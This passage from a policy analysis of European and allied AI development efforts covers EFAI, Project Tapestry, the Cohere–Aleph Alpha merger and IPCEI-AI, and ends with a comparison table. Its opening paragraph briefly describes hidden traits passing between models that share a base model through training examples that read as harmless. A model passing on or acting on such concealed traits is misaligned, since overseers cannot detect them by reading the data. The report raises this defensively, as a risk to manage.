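Sharing a base model would also create a less obvious risk. Hidden traits, such as the preference for owls that Cloud and colleagues studied, pass most easily between models with the same base. If the Swiss version wrote training examples for the Japanese one, it could pass on a flaw that nobody would find by reading the examples. Countries would need to record which versions produced their training data and, ideally, test the results with a model from outside Tapestry.

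### Canada and Germany

Canada and Germany have gone furthest in combining their AI developers. In February 2026 the two governments launched a Sovereign Technology Alliance to work together on AI and reduce their dependence on foreign suppliers. Two months later Cohere, Canada's best-known AI developer, and Aleph Alpha, its German counterpart, announced that they would merge. The Schwarz Group planned to invest about $600 million in Cohere as part of the deal.

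The merger of Cohere and Aleph Alpha is the clearest recent case of one allied developer absorbing another. Cohere had trained its own base models, called Command, and Aleph Alpha had trained Luminous and Pharia. The combined company has little reason to pay for both. Cohere is much larger, so the German company's models are more likely to be dropped.

However, Aleph Alpha had largely left the race before the merger. In 2024 its founder, Jonas Andrulis, said that a European language model was not enough to build a business on, and the company turned to helping firms and public bodies use AI. The joint venture is therefore credited with an exit that had already begun, as Airbus was with the European airliner makers that preceded it. But Aleph Alpha had been developing a model that reads text without first cutting it into a fixed set of fragments. That step makes most language models less efficient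 in languages such as Finnish. If Cohere dropped the work, Europe would lose one of its more unusual approaches.

The merged company's owners decide what to train. Canada and Germany can buy its products, help it find computing power and introduce it to customers, but neither government runs it, and no treaty required the merger. The alliance therefore isn't a joint project in the full sense, although it may achieve some of the same things with far less negotiation.

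It doesn't produce a frontier developer either. Cohere designs its models mainly for businesses that want to run them on their own machines. Command A, released in 2025, needed only two GPUs, which suits customers such as banks but suggests that Cohere was making little effort to match the largest models. Like Europe's open-weight models, Cohere's were at least 93 days behind on Raschka's index. $600 million is about what Anthropic spends on computing in five or six days.

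The Schwarz Group now supports both the merged company and EFAI. Its investment in Cohere equals more than half of what EFAI's private partners have pledged in total. If EFAI develops a promising architecture, Cohere would be a natural company to turn it into a product. European and Canadian public research would then strengthen an existing line of models, and EFAI would not need to become a commercial developer itself.

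### Nineteen states and industrial AI

IPCEI-AI has the largest membership of the new programmes. An "Important Project of Common European Interest" (IPCEI) is a category in EU law that lets member states subsidise projects that would otherwise break state aid rules. In September, Krempl (2026) reported in *Europe’s billion-euro offensive* that 19 countries were taking part and that more than €10 billion would go to European industrial technologies.

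Each government in an IPCEI chooses companies in its own country and pays them from its own funds, so there is usually no common budget. The companies have to cooperate across borders and share some of the results, and the Commission has to approve the aid. In 2023, for an earlier IPCEI on cloud computing, the Commission let seven states give 19 companies up to €1.2 billion and expected private investors to add another €1.4 billion.

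IPCEI-AI's €10 billion is about ten times EFAI's starting budget, but comparing the two directly would be misleading. An equal split would give each country around €530 million to divide among its own companies. Much of the money will probably help manufacturers use AI in factories, vehicles and machines. A government could also fund a developer of base models, and even €100 million would make a big difference to a small one.

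This funding arrangement makes absorption unlikely, because every government has a reason to support its own companies and none has to close anything to take part. It is also a poor way to reach the frontier, because it spreads money across many firms. If 19 governments each fund several firms, they may get dozens of useful industrial systems but no model that competes with Claude.

### What exists so far

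The table applies the same test to each effort and separates what its founders have announced from what they had built by early December 2026.

| | Announced | Built so far | Own base model? | Near the frontier? | National efforts | Change in frontier developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EFAI | Open research laboratory, more than €1 billion | Nothing yet, start planned for spring 2027 | Probably, for research | No | Continue | 0 |
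| Eight-company pledge | Joint AI projects | Nothing jointly, though Mistral already has models | No shared one | No | Continue, with possible new orders for Mistral | 0 |
| ELAI | Virtual institute in 17 countries | A network that has won EU backing | No commitment to one | No | Continue | 0 |
| Project Tapestry | Shared base model with national versions | No frontier model | Yes, one for all members | Not yet | Could give up separate base models | 0 now, +1 if it reaches the frontier |
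| Canada–Germany alliance | Cooperation between governments, merger of Cohere and Aleph Alpha | Two companies' existing models | Yes, Cohere's | No | Aleph Alpha's line likely to end | 0 |
| IPCEI-AI | More than €10 billion for industrial AI in 19 states | No shared model | No shared one | No | Continue, with subsidies | 0 |

The zeros for EFAI and Tapestry are the least certain. EFAI's founders could turn it towards frontier models by giving it a much larger budget and putting most of its computing time into one training run. The first sign would be EFAI recruiting large teams for reinforcement learning and customer service as well as researchers with new ideas to test. For Tapestry, the equivalent sign would be a signed commitment from several institutions to reserve their machines for the same run.
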